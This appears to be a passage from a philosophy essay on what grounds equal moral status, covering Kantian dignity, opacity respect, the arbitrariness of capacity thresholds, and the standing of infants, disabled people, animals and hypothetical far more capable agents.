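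Kantians might instead appeal to conscience and say that any sane adult can tell right from wrong. Arneson answers that moral problems can be extremely complicated, with no obvious limit to the reasoning they require. Perhaps dignity lies in doing what one believes to be right, even if one's conscience is "a broken thermometer". But when someone's moral judgements are always wrong, others may be safer if that person is too weak-willed to act on them. People also differ in strength of will, partly because of their genes and upbringing. Arneson expects that even the ability to try varies between people.

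Kantians can resist the general argument. Step 3 applies only when the moral property comes in degrees, and Kant contrasted dignity with price because things with a price can be compared and exchanged, while something with dignity has no equivalent. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask whether C has more dignity than A. This may explain what is wrong with ranking saints above villains, but Kantians must still explain how a capacity that comes in degrees can give rise to a status that does not.

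### Giving and heeding reasons

Allen Buchanan's account, which bases status on mutual accountability, may explain why differences above the line don't count. On this view, anyone who can ask others to justify their conduct, and can change their own when the reasons against it are good enough, is a full participant, however skilled they are. A poor debater may lose many arguments, but better debaters must still answer the poor debater's complaints.

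Like Andersson, Buchanan can explain the minimum by what it allows someone to do, without claiming that the capacity is valuable in a way that makes more of it better. But Buchanan's account applies much more widely, because people hold one another to account for killing and cruelty as well as for unfair shares. It also explains why the being that wants lunch does not qualify. That being can set an end, but nothing in the example suggests that it can understand or answer a complaint.

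Kirby's objection to bare properties still has some force here. The ability to respond to reasons comes in degrees, and adults hold older children partly accountable for their actions. Someone might conclude that people who understand moral reasons unusually well are fuller participants than everyone else. Buchanan's supporters can answer that such differences affect what people are to blame for. Someone who could not have understood a subtle moral consideration is less to blame for overlooking it, but that does not make it permissible to kill them. This answer is plausible because it gives the differences a moral role without letting them affect status. It would fail if the gap between two agents grew so large that one could not understand any demand the other made.

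### Opacity respect

Ian Carter's *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011) accepts that people's capacities differ but argues that respecting people means not taking the differences into account. Carter calls this opacity respect. To respect people as agents is to treat their choices as their own, without looking inside to evaluate the abilities that produced them. Someone who respects others in this way has no ranking of abilities to base unequal treatment on. A person who ranks saints above villains may be right that their capacities differ, but is wrong to treat the difference as a reason to give them different basic entitlements.

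Carter connects this duty with praise, blame and resentment, which people direct only at those they regard as responsible for their actions. As Kirby reconstructs the argument, if people examined one another's minds too closely, they would explain actions away and stop seeing each other as agents. Opacity respect prevents this. It also means that people treat everyone above the minimum as equally open to praise and blame, and so as entitled to the same basic treatment.

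But respect of this kind is appropriate only towards agents, so others must look closely enough to see whether someone meets the minimum. Adults may assess what a toddler can safely decide, and doctors may assess a patient with advanced dementia. Carter argues that they should look no further than the minimum, because reaching it gives a being the dignity of an agent, and further inspection would violate that dignity.

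Kirby finds this explanation incomplete. Carter says people have dignity because they have the minimum capacities, but the line looks arbitrary without an independent account of what makes that minimum special. The duty to respect opacity might also be stronger towards people with more agency, because if the duty is meant to protect agency, violating it would do more damage to those who have more to lose.

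Kirby also denies that looking inside destroys agency. The common-law defence of provocation reduces murder to manslaughter when the killer suffered a sudden loss of self-control. A court that accepts this defence has examined how much control the defendant had, yet still holds the defendant responsible. Christopher Bennett replies on Carter's behalf that the court is only establishing what the defendant really did, given their intentions and reasons. Kirby answers that the court can find this out only by looking inside. Carter's supporters might do better to point out that provocation concerns a brief episode rather than the basic capacities that opacity respect is about. They would still have to deal with defences based on lasting mental impairment.

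Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, describes respect as abstaining from acting on assessments of people's basic capacities once they are above the minimum. This is easier to comply with than a ban on noticing, since teachers can hardly avoid seeing that some students reason better than others. Carter adds three clarifications:

- Range properties are common in social life, and people can have good reasons to attend only to them without denying that the underlying differences exist.
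- A person's moral or political status is socially constructed, and ought to be constructed so that it depends on the range property and not directly on the underlying capacities.
- Only an empirical property, such as a range property, could be the basis of an equal status.

If moral status is socially constructed, it is more like the right to vote. People who confer it equally on everyone above a minimum need good reasons for doing so, but they do not have to show that the capacities themselves produce equality. This weakens the pressure to give more status to those with more capacity, but equal status then depends on whether those reasons are good and whom they apply to.

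### Equality relative to ability

Kirby suggests deriving an equality from the differences between people, instead of finding grounds for ignoring them. Boxes with volumes from one to a hundred cubic metres can hold very different amounts, but each can be empty, half full or full. Herbert Spiegelberg made a similar point about moral effort in an early essay on human equality. People with little ability can achieve less than people with great ability, but everyone can make good or bad use of the ability they have.

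Suppose an agent could achieve at most r units of good and achieves e. The moral value of its performance is then m = e/r. If A could achieve 10 units and achieves 8, its score is 0.8. If C could achieve 10,000 and achieves 2,000, its score is 0.2. C has done 250 times as much good, but A has made better use of its abilities. Both could have reached any score between 0 and 1, so they are equals in this respect despite C's greater ability.

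Kirby presents this as a direction for research, not a finished solution. It works perfectly only if every agent has a continuous range of options. The being that wants lunch makes only three choices in its life, so it could reach only a few scores, but it could still do its best or its worst. If that were enough for equality, the being would be the equal of an ordinary adult. Arneson's doubt about whether everyone is equally able to try also applies to Spiegelberg's argument.

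Even if all agents can earn the same score, it is unclear what that lets them claim from one another. Kirby imagines two equally virtuous people, one with the talent to lead a nation through crises and the other with abilities that confine them to village life. The leader's goodness affects millions of people, while the villager's affects a few. Kirby tentatively suggests that this is a kind of injustice, because people with the same chance to act well should also have, as far as possible, the same chance to make a difference. This argument supports more equal opportunities, but it would have to be extended considerably to show that killing the villager is as wrong as killing the leader.

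### Which defences would bind a far more capable agent

Some arguments for treating humans as equals depend on human weaknesses. Arneson considers giving up the claim that people really are equals but keeping equality as a practical guide. People would presume in favour of equal treatment and keep in mind how badly they measure one another's rational autonomy. Rational autonomy has many dimensions, a person may do well on one and poorly on another, and prejudice distorts people's judgments. McMahan adds that if the public came to believe that people with higher capacities had stronger protection, some people would almost certainly distort that belief to justify terrible acts.

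These are strong reasons for humans not to rank one another, but they give C little reason to treat A as an equal. C might measure capacities accurately and without prejudice, and a thousandfold difference is hard to mistake. These reasons also do not fully explain equality among humans. Arneson observes that people with severe cognitive disabilities have equal protection of the laws, although there is little doubt that their capacities are lower.

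Andersson's defence of Rawls depends on the agents cooperating. If A and C belong to the same cooperative scheme, C's greater inborn talents do not entitle it to demand a higher status. But if C lives apart from A, or takes what it wants, they have no joint product to divide, so no question of distributive justice arises between them. The argument that C's abilities are a matter of luck is also weaker if C developed them through long effort, although C may have been lucky to be capable of that effort.

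It is less clear whether Carter's defence would bind C. C could comply with the 2021 version even if it perceived A's capacities at a glance, because it would only have to refrain from acting on what it saw. But if A's equal status exists only because a human society constructed it, an outsider such as C could ask why it should respect that status. Carter could reply that everyone who deals with agents has reason to respect them, and so has reason to construct the same status. That would make the duty of respect universal, but C would then need a reason to accept the same minimum as humans rather than a higher one. If opacity also depends on the human practice of praising, blaming and resenting one another, C could deny that the duty applies to beings without that practice.

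Kant's theory would bind C without any of these conditions, because Kant ascribed dignity to rational beings as such, and C is one. The theory does not explain well why A and C have equal dignity, and this weakness is the same whether C is a superior alien or a clever neighbour. Spiegelberg's equality would also hold between A and C, since each can make the best or worst use of its abilities, but it is unclear how much that equality would protect A.

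Buchanan's criterion combines wide scope with a reasonably good explanation. A can tell C that it does not want to die, and C can understand this as an objection that it must answer. C may have justifications that A cannot follow, but patients can object to operations whose details they do not understand, and surgeons still owe them an answer. Critics have disputed whether the criterion would still protect ordinary persons if enhanced beings developed much more demanding practices. The criterion gives A no protection against a brilliant agent that cannot heed reasons from others, though such an agent could not be bound by any moral reasons.

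Even if all these defences fail, C does not automatically outrank A. McMahan ends by calling the foundations of equality "distressingly insecure", but he also asks which differences between people would count if any did. In one case, rescuers can save either a virtuous person or an unrepentant murderer of the same age who has served a just punishment and is no longer dangerous. His students unanimously chose the virtuous person. He finds ranking people by moral worth less repellent than ranking them by psychological capacity, although both conflict with equality. A ranking by moral worth would place a kind A above a cruel C, however much more intelligent C was.

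## Whether any particular line is arbitrary

Someone who can explain why differences above the line do not count must still say where the line goes. Most capacities that philosophers propose come in degrees, so wherever the line is, some beings may fall just short of it. The arbitrariness objection is that nothing explains why these beings should have a lower status than others almost exactly like them.

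### The objection

Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer give the objection its most careful statement in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, which they published online in November 2025. In outline, it runs:

1. If a being's status depends on having enough of a capacity, then some degree x is enough and some very slightly lower degree is not.
2. Nothing about so small a difference explains why status changes there.
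3. So it is arbitrary to put the line at x.

This is different from a slippery-slope argument. Tooley draws the distinction in *Abortion and Infanticide*, using the case of a developing human. Opponents of abortion ask only that anyone who permits killing a zygote but forbids killing a baby point to a difference that matters. They need not argue that the two killings are equally wrong because a zygote develops continuously into a baby, which would be a bad argument, since many small changes can add up to a large one.

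Suppose a capacity runs from 0 to 10, the line is at 5, and three beings have capacities of 4.9, 5.0 and 9. The arbitrariness objection is that the beings at 4.9 and 5.0 have different statuses although they are nearly alike. This differs from the variations objection, which concerns the equal status of the beings at 5.0 and 9 despite the large gap between them. Someone who thinks the capacity has no moral importance is making a third objection, to the choice of scale. The arbitrariness objection would remain even if everyone agreed on which capacity matters and on the equality of all beings above the line.

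Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, objects that the location of cognitive thresholds for moral status is unavoidably arbitrary, and that they tie an insignificant factual difference to a momentous difference in status. A theory that explained why a large jump in status comes where it does would answer both objections. A theory with only a small jump might answer the second but not the first.

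Both complaints apply to McMahan's theory of killing. On his theory, people may trade off the interests of beings below a "threshold of respect", but may not sacrifice those above it for the greater good. Children's minds develop gradually, so at some point a slight improvement would have to move a child across the threshold. The philosopher Tim Mulgan objected that McMahan combined a view of the world in which properties vary continuously with Kantian intuitions that need sharp boundaries. McMahan conceded that Mulgan was "obviously right" to call this combination unstable.

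### Vague lines

Defenders of thresholds usually answer that the line is vague but that the vagueness is harmless. Buchanan allows that the capacity for mutual accountability may have a fuzzy lower boundary, but points out that some beings uncontroversially have it. Carter thinks any threshold of such fundamental importance is bound to be vague. In *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism*, Christiano (2014) accepts that people may not know exactly when they have crossed the line.

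Floris and Timmer distinguish vague lines from arbitrary ones. A line is arbitrary if nobody has sufficient reason to put it at one degree rather than another. It is vague if some degrees clearly confer the status, others clearly do not, and the degrees in between have no definite answer, even for someone who knows everything about the beings.

They then develop the appeal to vagueness further than its supporters had. Almost everyone would agree that a minimum voting age of 3 is too low and one of 30 is too high, and further argument might narrow the range to between 16 and 21. A defender of the threshold could similarly argue that full status begins somewhere between 4 and 6 on the scale. The position of this zone would not be arbitrary, only the decisions about how to treat beings inside it, and people could make those cautiously.

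One of Floris and Timmer's replies is that the zone has edges of its own. If it begins at 4, a being at 3.9 clearly lacks full status while a being at 4.0 is a borderline case, and nothing explains that difference either. Without such edges, they argue, the zone would spread over the whole scale. This argument is too quick, because the zone's edges can themselves be vague without the zone covering the whole scale. Nobody can name the exact height at which people stop being clearly short and become borderline cases, but a person over two metres tall is still clearly tall.

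Critics also reply that vagueness matters more when the stakes are higher. A parent can tell a child to play outside until it gets dark because little depends on the exact minute, but much more depends on whether others may kill a being for their own benefit. Caution helps in deciding how to treat a borderline being, but it is most natural as a response to ignorance. If the line is vague because no fact settles which side the being falls on, there is nothing to be ignorant of. Defenders must therefore explain why a being with no definite claim to full status should receive all the protection that comes with it.

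Vague thresholds do less harm in theories of how to share out goods. *Thresholds in Distributive Justice* (Timmer 2021) argues that these theories can meet the arbitrariness objection. People who disagree about the exact poverty line can still agree that some levels of income clearly amount to deprivation, which is sometimes all they need to know. A family just above the poverty line is nearly as badly off as one just below it, so a government can give them similar help. But on the usual view of full moral status, a being just below the line lacks a protection that almost nothing can override.

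Christiano does not think that vagueness is enough either. He argues that a genuine threshold needs a huge difference in capacity between beings below it and beings at it, and only negligible differences for some way above it. He complains that Rawls and others never defended such a break. His own candidate is the ability to reflect on norms, which other animals seem to lack. He considers this a real but somewhat fuzzy discontinuity, and admits that it meets only the first requirement, because people still differ in how well they reflect.

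The contrast is good evidence of a gap between typical adults of different species, but much weaker evidence of a gap in the scale of capacity itself, because every human adult passed through the stages in between as a child.

### Freezing points and pass marks

Gradual changes sometimes have sharp results. Water freezes at a certain temperature, an aircraft breaks the sound barrier at a certain speed, and a student passes a test at a certain mark. Rawls's range property has the same structure, so a defender might say that being a person is also a yes-or-no matter, even though the underlying abilities vary.

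Floris and Timmer reply that something explains where the line falls in each of these examples. Physical laws explain why water freezes at a particular temperature, and the examiners' rules explain why a particular mark is a pass. No known law of nature connects a particular amount of reasoning ability with a right not to be killed. A society could set the line by convention, as examiners do, but conventions can just as easily exclude disabled people, children or other species.

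Another option is to base moral status on a property that doesn't depend on anything that comes in degrees. Paul Taylor holds that all living things have moral status because each is a "teleological center of life", something that can preserve itself and pursue its own good. Floris and Timmer answer that this property still depends on a list of simpler abilities, and that nothing settles which abilities belong on the list. Taylor's list includes reproduction, while Mary Anne Warren's minimum is the ability to produce energy and keep one's internal states within limits compatible with survival. A sterile mule would therefore meet Warren's standard but might not meet Taylor's.

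This reply is less convincing, because a dispute about whether reproduction matters looks like a dispute about which capacity confers status. Floris and Timmer insist that the two disputes differ, since both sides could agree that being a centre of life is what matters and disagree only about what that consists of. Even so, the original objection was so troubling because it placed two nearly identical beings on either side of a line, and this dispute does not.

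A defender might instead argue that simpler abilities produce something new when they combine in the right way. Floris and Timmer call such theories "click views". They think one could be plausible for a basic property such as consciousness, but they know of none for autonomy or rational agency. *Being a World Unto One's Self* bases full and equal status on phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the individual. That would make many animals the moral equals of humans, so it could not support a line between them.

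Even consciousness may not begin at a precise point. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan assumes that a fetal brain needs some minimum of connections between its cortical neurons before it can be conscious. But he denies that there must be an exact number at which one more synapse makes consciousness possible.

### Any degree at all

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, Shelly Kagan proposes that every being with any autonomy has at least some rights that limit what others may do to it for the greater good, and that these rights grow stronger as autonomy increases. He therefore doesn't have to choose how much autonomy is enough for a being to have such rights. He sees no justification for a sharp cutoff, wherever it is placed.

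On this view, where autonomy begins seems to be a scientific question. To choose between options, a being must be able to take in, understand and remember information. If a being has too little of these abilities to make choices, even by a small margin, it has no choices for others to respect.

Floris and Timmer object that scientists cannot find the point where autonomy begins until someone says what minimal autonomy consists of. Measuring an animal's memory, for example, doesn't show how much memory autonomy requires. The objection is fair, but it does little to weaken Kagan's own version. If rights are very weak at first and become stronger as autonomy increases, a being that has barely begun to be autonomous has only slightly more protection than one that has not, so an error about the starting point would matter very little.

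The objection is more serious if any degree of autonomy confers full and equal status, because Arneson's being that wants lunch would then be the equal of an ordinary adult. If status instead rises with autonomy, that being has very little status, but ordinary adults are no longer strictly equal. The inequality among adults is smaller if status rises more slowly at higher levels of autonomy, but it doesn't disappear.

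Kagan calls this last difficulty "the problem of normal variation". He is mostly untroubled by it, because the differences among ordinary adults are trivial compared with the difference between a person and a fly. For readers who want strict equality, he suggests judging moral rules by how well they would work for agents with realistic limits on their knowledge and motivation. The more levels of status there are, the more often people will put a being in the wrong one, so he proposes only about six and expects all normal adults to fall into the same one.

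Floris and Timmer answer that this brings back thresholds, and the arbitrariness objection with them. Kagan could reply that his levels are practical rules, like a minimum voting age, and that a rule can be worth adopting even if its exact cutoff is arbitrary. But this defence depends on the limits of the agents who use the rule, and Kagan accepts that more capable agents might be able to use more levels. Like the other practical arguments for equality, it therefore gives an agent such as C little reason to treat A as its equal.

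### A status in between

McMahan proposes giving beings near the line a status of their own. In *The Ethics of Killing*, he supposes for the sake of argument that the capacity for autonomy is what makes a being worthy of respect. This capacity requires abilities such as imagining alternative futures, deliberating about them and acting for reasons. Four-year-olds seem to lack at least some of these. If they fall below the line, killing one is less wrong than killing an adult, but most people think it is at least as wrong.

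McMahan replaces the sharp line with a broad band. Children are clearly not autonomous for at least their first year or two, and clearly are by six or seven. In between, there may be no definite answer. He then considers how to treat children in the band. If they count as below the line, their status still changes abruptly when they leave the band, and four-year-olds remain excluded from full protection. If they count as above it, four-year-olds have full protection, but the abrupt change comes when children enter the band, and gorillas with similar capacities may have to be included too.

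The third option, which McMahan prefers, is an intermediate status. Others may not freely sacrifice a being in the band for the greater good, but its protection is weaker than an adult's. Higher primates may share this status, a result McMahan welcomes. This option changes the theory of status itself and is not just a cautious policy for doubtful cases. McMahan acknowledges that he leaves unresolved what the intermediate status requires of someone considering killing such a being.

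Ebert argues that the intermediate status fails to address the problem. One reason to agree is that a single intermediate level creates two lines. If status is 0 below a capacity of 4, one half from 4 to 6, and 1 above 6, there are two unexplained jumps instead of one, though each is half as large. McMahan's later version, in which protection rises steadily between two lines, can remove the jumps. The point where protection starts to rise is still arbitrary, but very little depends on it.

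However, neither version gives a four-year-old in the band as much protection as an adult. McMahan began from the conviction that killing the child is at least as wrong as killing an adult, so he has only made the exclusion of young children less severe.

### The moderate discontinuity view

Floris and Timmer conclude that theories of moral status cannot avoid arbitrary lines, and that less should therefore depend on them. On their moderate discontinuity view, beings just above and just below a line should differ moderately in status. If two beings on opposite sides differ greatly, this should be mainly because they are far from the line, not because it lies between them.

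A threshold view of moral status can take at least three forms. Status may jump moderately at the threshold and keep rising above it, make a somewhat larger jump and then stay level, or rise to the threshold without a jump and stop there. Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on “Full” Moral Status*, discusses a similar principle, accepted by some philosophers, that status is proportional to a being's morally relevant properties up to a threshold.

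The table compares four rules for assigning status to beings at or above the line at 5, using the same beings with capacities of 4.9, 5.0 and 9. Under all four rules, status multiplies the weight of a being's interests, and below the line it equals capacity.

| Rule at or above 5 | Status at 4.9 | Status at 5.0 | Status at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large jump, then level: status is 50 | 4.9 | 50 | 50 |
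| Small jump, then level: status is 6 | 4.9 | 6 | 6 |
| Small jump, then rising: status is 6 + 11(c − 5) | 4.9 | 6 | 50 |
| No jump, then level: status is 5 | 4.9 | 5 | 5 |

With the large jump, a loss to the being at 4.9 matters more than a loss to the being at 5.0 only if it is more than ten times as great. With the small jump, it needs to be only about 1.2 times as great. If the line had been at 4.8, the two beings would have been equals. The line is equally arbitrary in both cases, but misplacing it does far less harm when the jump is small.

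### Equality or superiority

Many philosophers believe that persons are equal and have a much higher status than animals. Floris and Timmer conclude from their view that no principled theory can combine these two beliefs. In their example, a dolphin is just below the line, a three-year-old child is just above it and a typical adult is far above it. If the jump in status at the line is moderate, the child's interests count for only a little more than the dolphin's. If the adult is the child's equal, the adult's interests also count for only a little more than the dolphin's.

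The reasoning is easy to check with the three beings in the table. Writing s(c) for the status of a being with capacity c:

s(9)/s(4.9) = [s(9)/s(5.0)] × [s(5.0)/s(4.9)]

The left side is the adult's advantage over the being just below the line. On the right, the first ratio measures inequality above the line and the second measures the jump. If everyone above the line is equal, the first ratio is 1, so the adult's whole advantage must come from the jump. If the jump is only from 4.9 to 6, as in the third row of the table, the adult must count for more than eight times as much as the being at 5.0 to have a tenfold advantage over the being at 4.9.

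Floris and Timmer think hardly anyone would accept such inequality among persons, so they reject the belief that persons have a much higher status than animals. On this view, if dolphins and great apes are close to the line, their interests could outweigh important human ones, such as expanding commercial farming into habitats the animals need to survive.

The conclusion follows for animals near the line, but not for all animals. In the second row of the table, a being at 0.1 counts for only a sixtieth as much as a person, although the jump is small and persons are equal. Status might also rise very steeply without jumping. The smooth curve in the earlier discussion of superior aliens gives a cow almost no weight beside an adult and makes adults at 9 and 10 almost equal, but it gives a being at 5 a weight of only one half. Adults can therefore count for far more than cows and almost equally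 with one another, but beings in between count for much less than adults. Even if no animal came close to the line, young children would still pass through this part of the scale.

A defender of a large jump in moral status can also question whether an unexplained line must mark only a small difference. Floris and Timmer call a line arbitrary when people lack sufficient justification for its location, but there may be a justification that nobody has found. People knew that water froze at a particular temperature long before they could explain why. This comparison helps the defender only a little, because people could see water freeze, whereas nobody can observe a sudden change in moral status. The evidence for a jump is mainly intuitions about clear cases, and a steep but gradual rise would fit those equally well.

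A different defence is that the protection does not come in degrees. Buchanan (2012) says in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative* that his view rests partly on the assumption that moral status is a threshold concept. Christiano argues that rational beings may not be used merely for other people's purposes, and that this principle leaves no room for using some of them part of the time. If a being is either available for use or not, with nothing in between, the jump in protection must be large wherever it comes.

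But protection against sacrifice can be stronger or weaker. A rule might permit killing one being to save ten others but not to save two, and permit killing a different being only to save a much larger number. Christiano allows that extreme circumstances can override the principle, and that differences in rational capacity might affect its strength. If the occupants of a lifeboat had to push someone overboard, those differences might give them a reason to choose the person with the least capacity. If protection can vary in strength among persons, there seems to be no reason it could not also increase gradually as a being approaches personhood.

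The most promising way to defend a large jump is to identify a new ability that beings have at the line, such as understanding a complaint and answering it. Two beings might differ only slightly in memory and attention, yet only one might have this ability, and that difference would be important even though its causes were small. The defender would have to show that the ability arrives all at once, but children seem to acquire it over several years. The evidence better supports a large difference between clear cases, with a gradual rise between them.

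A gradual rise would matter to agent A, whose capacity of 10 is only slightly above the line at 8 in the earlier example. If protection increased steadily from nothing at 5 to full strength at 12, A would have about 70 per cent of full protection, while B and C, with capacities of 100 and 10,000, would have all of it.

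## Humans and animals below the line

Most young children will cross the line within a few years, but some people never will. Most people believe that infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities have full moral status and that nearly all animals lack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the commonsense view and concludes that no existing theory of what grounds moral status fully accounts for it.

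The difficulty shows up on the scale used earlier. Suppose that a newborn has a capacity of 1, as a cow does, and that a dog and an adult with a very severe cognitive disability both have a capacity of 2. A line at 8 excludes all four. A line low enough to include the newborn also includes the cow and the dog. No line on this scale includes both humans and excludes both animals. The argument from humans with limited capacities puts the point in general terms:

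1. If a certain amount of some mental capacity is what gives a being full moral status, then beings with equal amounts of it have an equal claim to that status.
2. Some humans have no more of any such capacity than some animals have.
3. So either those humans lack full moral status or those animals have it.

Philosophers usually offer the argument on behalf of animals, but it can also lower the standing of the humans below the line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* uses medical research to show what is at stake. Scientists are allowed to perform painful and often lethal experiments on primates if the likely benefit to human health is large enough, but not on a person who is no better able than a primate to understand the research or consent to it.

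The philosopher Eva Kittay rejects premise 2 because she sees no reason to assume that any human's capacities are so limited. McMahan replies that brains develop gradually, so some people's development has very probably stopped before they acquired these capacities. Even if he is right, it is hard to be sure that any particular person lacks them, since tests can miss unusual and non-verbal ways of thinking. But premise 2 doesn't depend on disability, because newborns cannot yet reason, plan or answer a complaint either.

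McMahan accepts the conclusion and thinks people should narrow the gap mainly by treating animals better, though he admits that this cannot close it entirely. Infants with anencephaly, who are born without the higher brain, are not conscious. If killing them is seriously wrong, and equal capacities require equal protection, then killing an animal that has no consciousness is seriously wrong too.

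### Potential and undeveloped capacities

One way for a threshold to include most infants but exclude dogs is to count the capacities that a being could develop. Joel Feinberg objected that potential does not give a being present rights, since a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army. Defenders answer that potential sometimes matters now. Schools give extra lessons to musically promising children, and adults would wrong children by failing to prepare them to vote. These examples support a duty to protect a child's development, which killing the child would end, but they don't show that the child already has an adult's status. Counting potential also gives early fetuses full status, and it still excludes people whose impairments are permanent.

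Some philosophers have widened the idea to include those people. Matthew Liao proposes that having the genetic basis for moral agency is enough, which also includes nearly all embryos. Kagan and Jonathan Surovell appeal to the fact that a severely disabled human could have had the capacities of a typical adult. David DeGrazia asks why having been unlucky should confer moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's disability entry similarly compares such status to "a consolation prize for a near miss".

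In *The Unity of the Moral Domain*, Fix argues that infants already have practical reason, in an undeveloped state. Neither a newborn nor a rock can speak, but the same upbringing would teach only the newborn to do so, which means the newborn must already have something the rock lacks. Fix holds that a being either has this capacity or does not, and that only its development comes in degrees. Fix concludes that all humans can be wronged equally, although only those who have developed the capacity far enough can do wrong. Fix uses the same distinction to answer Arneson's example of a being that wants only lunch. Anyone who stole its fries would wrong it, even though others owe it different things than they owe an ordinary adult.

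The comparison with the rock works for a newborn who will learn to speak, but not for a child who could never learn, however they were raised. Fix includes such children, and even infants with anencephaly, arguing that they have practical reason "by nature" but cannot develop it. This argument seems to rely on the kind of being they are rather than on what they can do, so it needs the same defence as the appeal to species.

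### Less demanding capacities

Another repair is to look for a capacity that more humans have, such as the ability to communicate or to give and receive love. Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum have developed the most detailed version. They argue that a beginner who slowly presses piano keys under a teacher's guidance is already playing the piano, though incompletely. In the same way, a baby who takes turns smiling with a parent is incompletely following a rule, because the parent is reasonably trying to raise a child who can reason. Many people with severe disabilities also qualify. Reasoning is part of human flourishing, so their carers can treat it as a standard even when they cannot expect the person to reach it. A dog can flourish without reasoning, so its owner has no such standard.

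Jaworska and Tannenbaum's account explains how a baby and a dog with similar abilities could differ in moral status. But it excludes people who cannot imitate reasoning in any form, and they argue only that the baby's status is higher than the dog's, so it may still be less than full. The account also depends on what counts as flourishing for a human, so part of the explanation again comes from the species.

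### Species membership

Many defenders of full moral status for every human base it on belonging to a species whose normal members can reason. It would be simpler to say that being human is enough. But if Martians were as intelligent as humans, it would be arbitrary to give full status to a severely impaired human and not to an equally impaired Martian.

McMahan tests the view that moral status depends on what is normal for a species by imagining a group of cognitively enhanced "Superchimps". If they came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, reasoning would become normal for the species, and on this view the ordinary chimpanzees would rise in status without changing. Defenders can answer that a species norm is not a statistical average. They must still explain why the abilities of some members should determine how the other members should be treated, an idea McMahan regards as a kind of moral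 alchemy.

Humanists such as Cora Diamond and Stephen Mulhall think this demand rests on a mistake about the word "human". People who learn the concept also learn that humans have names and must not be eaten, even after death. On this view, someone with a severe disability is a fellow human who has suffered a misfortune, and nobody needs a further fact to justify treating that person as a fellow human. This view describes ordinary moral thought well, but it is unclear whether it gives intelligent Martians, who may have no such concept, any reason to respect humans.

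### Protection through other people

T. M. Scanlon suggests that humans have a strong reason to give anyone born to a human the same status as themselves. This reason is not impartial, and McMahan points out that Martians would not have it. Agent C could therefore accept Scanlon's account and still owe a human infant nothing. A rule based on species norms would protect the infant from C, but only if C recognised the norm.

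Status by proxy relies on a trustee who reasons for someone who cannot. Scanlon's trustee asks which principles the disabled person could reasonably reject if they could understand the question. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers compare a trustee's thinking to an artificial leg, which does part of the work of a missing one. However, if the trustee does all the thinking, it is hard to see how the thoughts belong to the disabled person. A trustee could also speak for a chimpanzee, unless there is some reason only humans can have trustees.

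With courtesy status, strangers treat a disabled person well out of respect for the relatives who love that person. The main objection is that people whose relatives have died or abandoned them would lose most of their protection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's disability entry proposes presuming that every human has full status. People tend to underestimate those with cognitive disabilities, and wrongly excluding someone is terrible. The presumption can also help make itself true, because people who receive speech, gestures and affection often develop abilities they otherwise would not. But if the presumption rested only on the risk of error, better tests could justify excluding some people, and their exclusion would count as moral progress. Better tests would not remove the benefit of treating people as able to respond, but that benefit does not extend to those who cannot respond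 at all.

### Sentience as the only line

Singer avoids these repairs by weighing interests equally and drawing the only line at sentience. Nearly all infants and disabled people qualify in their own right, and so do many animals. Singer can still favour a being with plans for the future, because it may lose more by dying. But his view cannot explain why an infant who will soon die of a disease should have more protection than a dog, since the two have similar interests.

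Singer's version also offers little protection against being killed and replaced. He imagines his daughter Naomi objecting that death would take everything from their dog Max, and replies that they could have another dog bred, which would have good experiences in Max's place. Korsgaard (2011), in *Interacting with Animals*, answers that this treats Max as a place where good experiences happen, when they matter because they are good for Max. She adds that the same reasoning would make people replaceable, since a new person could also have satisfying memories and plans. This is a strong objection to Singer's utilitarianism, but someone could keep the line at sentience and give every being above it a right not to be killed.

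Recent work has focused on beings that may or may not be sentient. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch argues that when sentience is a realistic possibility, societies should take proportionate precautions against causing gratuitous suffering. Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025) argues that beings with a non-negligible chance of mattering morally deserve at least some consideration, though neither proposal requires treating such beings as the equals of people.

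*Artificial Persons* (2026), which discusses the moral status of AI systems, argues that sentience is too slight a basis for equality, because the grounds for a status should be proportionate to its importance. Minimal sentience should not make a being the equal of a person. On this view, sentience is enough for moral consideration, but equality depends on Rawls's two moral powers. Singer has a good reply, which is that a being with minimal sentience has very slight interests, so giving them equal weight changes little. The objection is stronger against a theory that gives every sentient being an equal right not to be killed.

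### Adding the reduction of suffering

Braus (2025), in *Moral status, suffering, and compassion*, bases moral status on both sentience and how reliably a being's continued existence reduces suffering overall. Honeybees and mosquitoes may be equally sentient, but bees pollinate plants that feed other animals and mosquitoes spread disease, so Braus gives bees higher status. Braus would also save a guide dog over a violent psychopath if a lifeboat had to lose one of them. On this view, status can be negative, which may justify confining or killing a being to prevent further suffering.

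Braus ranks humans as a species well above other animals because human compassion extends to strangers and other species. Individual humans vary so widely that some fall below animals in this ranking. Braus still gives infants and people with severe disabilities a higher status than animals because denying them that status would distress the people who care about them.

This has the same weakness as courtesy status, since it protects infants for other people's sake. Similarly, the bees' pollination is a reason to preserve them because other beings benefit. Braus replies that for a consequentialist all moral status comes from consequences, including the status that sentience confers. That is consistent, but it gives up the idea that a being matters for its own sake, and with it equality among persons. Braus accepts, for example, that a lifeboat's passengers would preserve a doctor's life longer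 than a farmer's.

Braus also applies the theory to a hypothetical superintelligent AI that is more sentient than humans. It would lose status by causing needless suffering, so its greater capacities would not entitle it to exploit people. But Braus also imagines angels who can suffer as much as humans and are far better at relieving suffering. Braus holds that the angels' interests should take priority in any vital conflict. If C behaved like these angels, A would have to give way to it in such a conflict.

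### Kantian accounts of animals

Kant denied that people owe animals anything directly. He opposed cruelty to them because it dulls the sympathy people need in dealing with one another. *A Direct Kantian Duty to Animals* (Cholbi 2014) cites research showing that cruelty to animals, especially by children and adolescents, predicts later violence. That research supports Kant's practical advice, although it doesn't prove that the cruelty causes the violence. But Kant was mistaken about who is wronged. As Fix argues, someone who sets a cat on fire wrongs the cat, whatever the effect on the person's character.

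Several Kantians have tried to give animals direct moral standing. Allen Wood argues that respect for reason includes respect for its fragments, such as desire and preference, which many animals have. In *Meriting Concern and Meriting Respect*, Garthoff objects by analogy that someone who values a motorway network because it makes travel efficient has reason to value its bridges, but not a bridge that the network does not reach.

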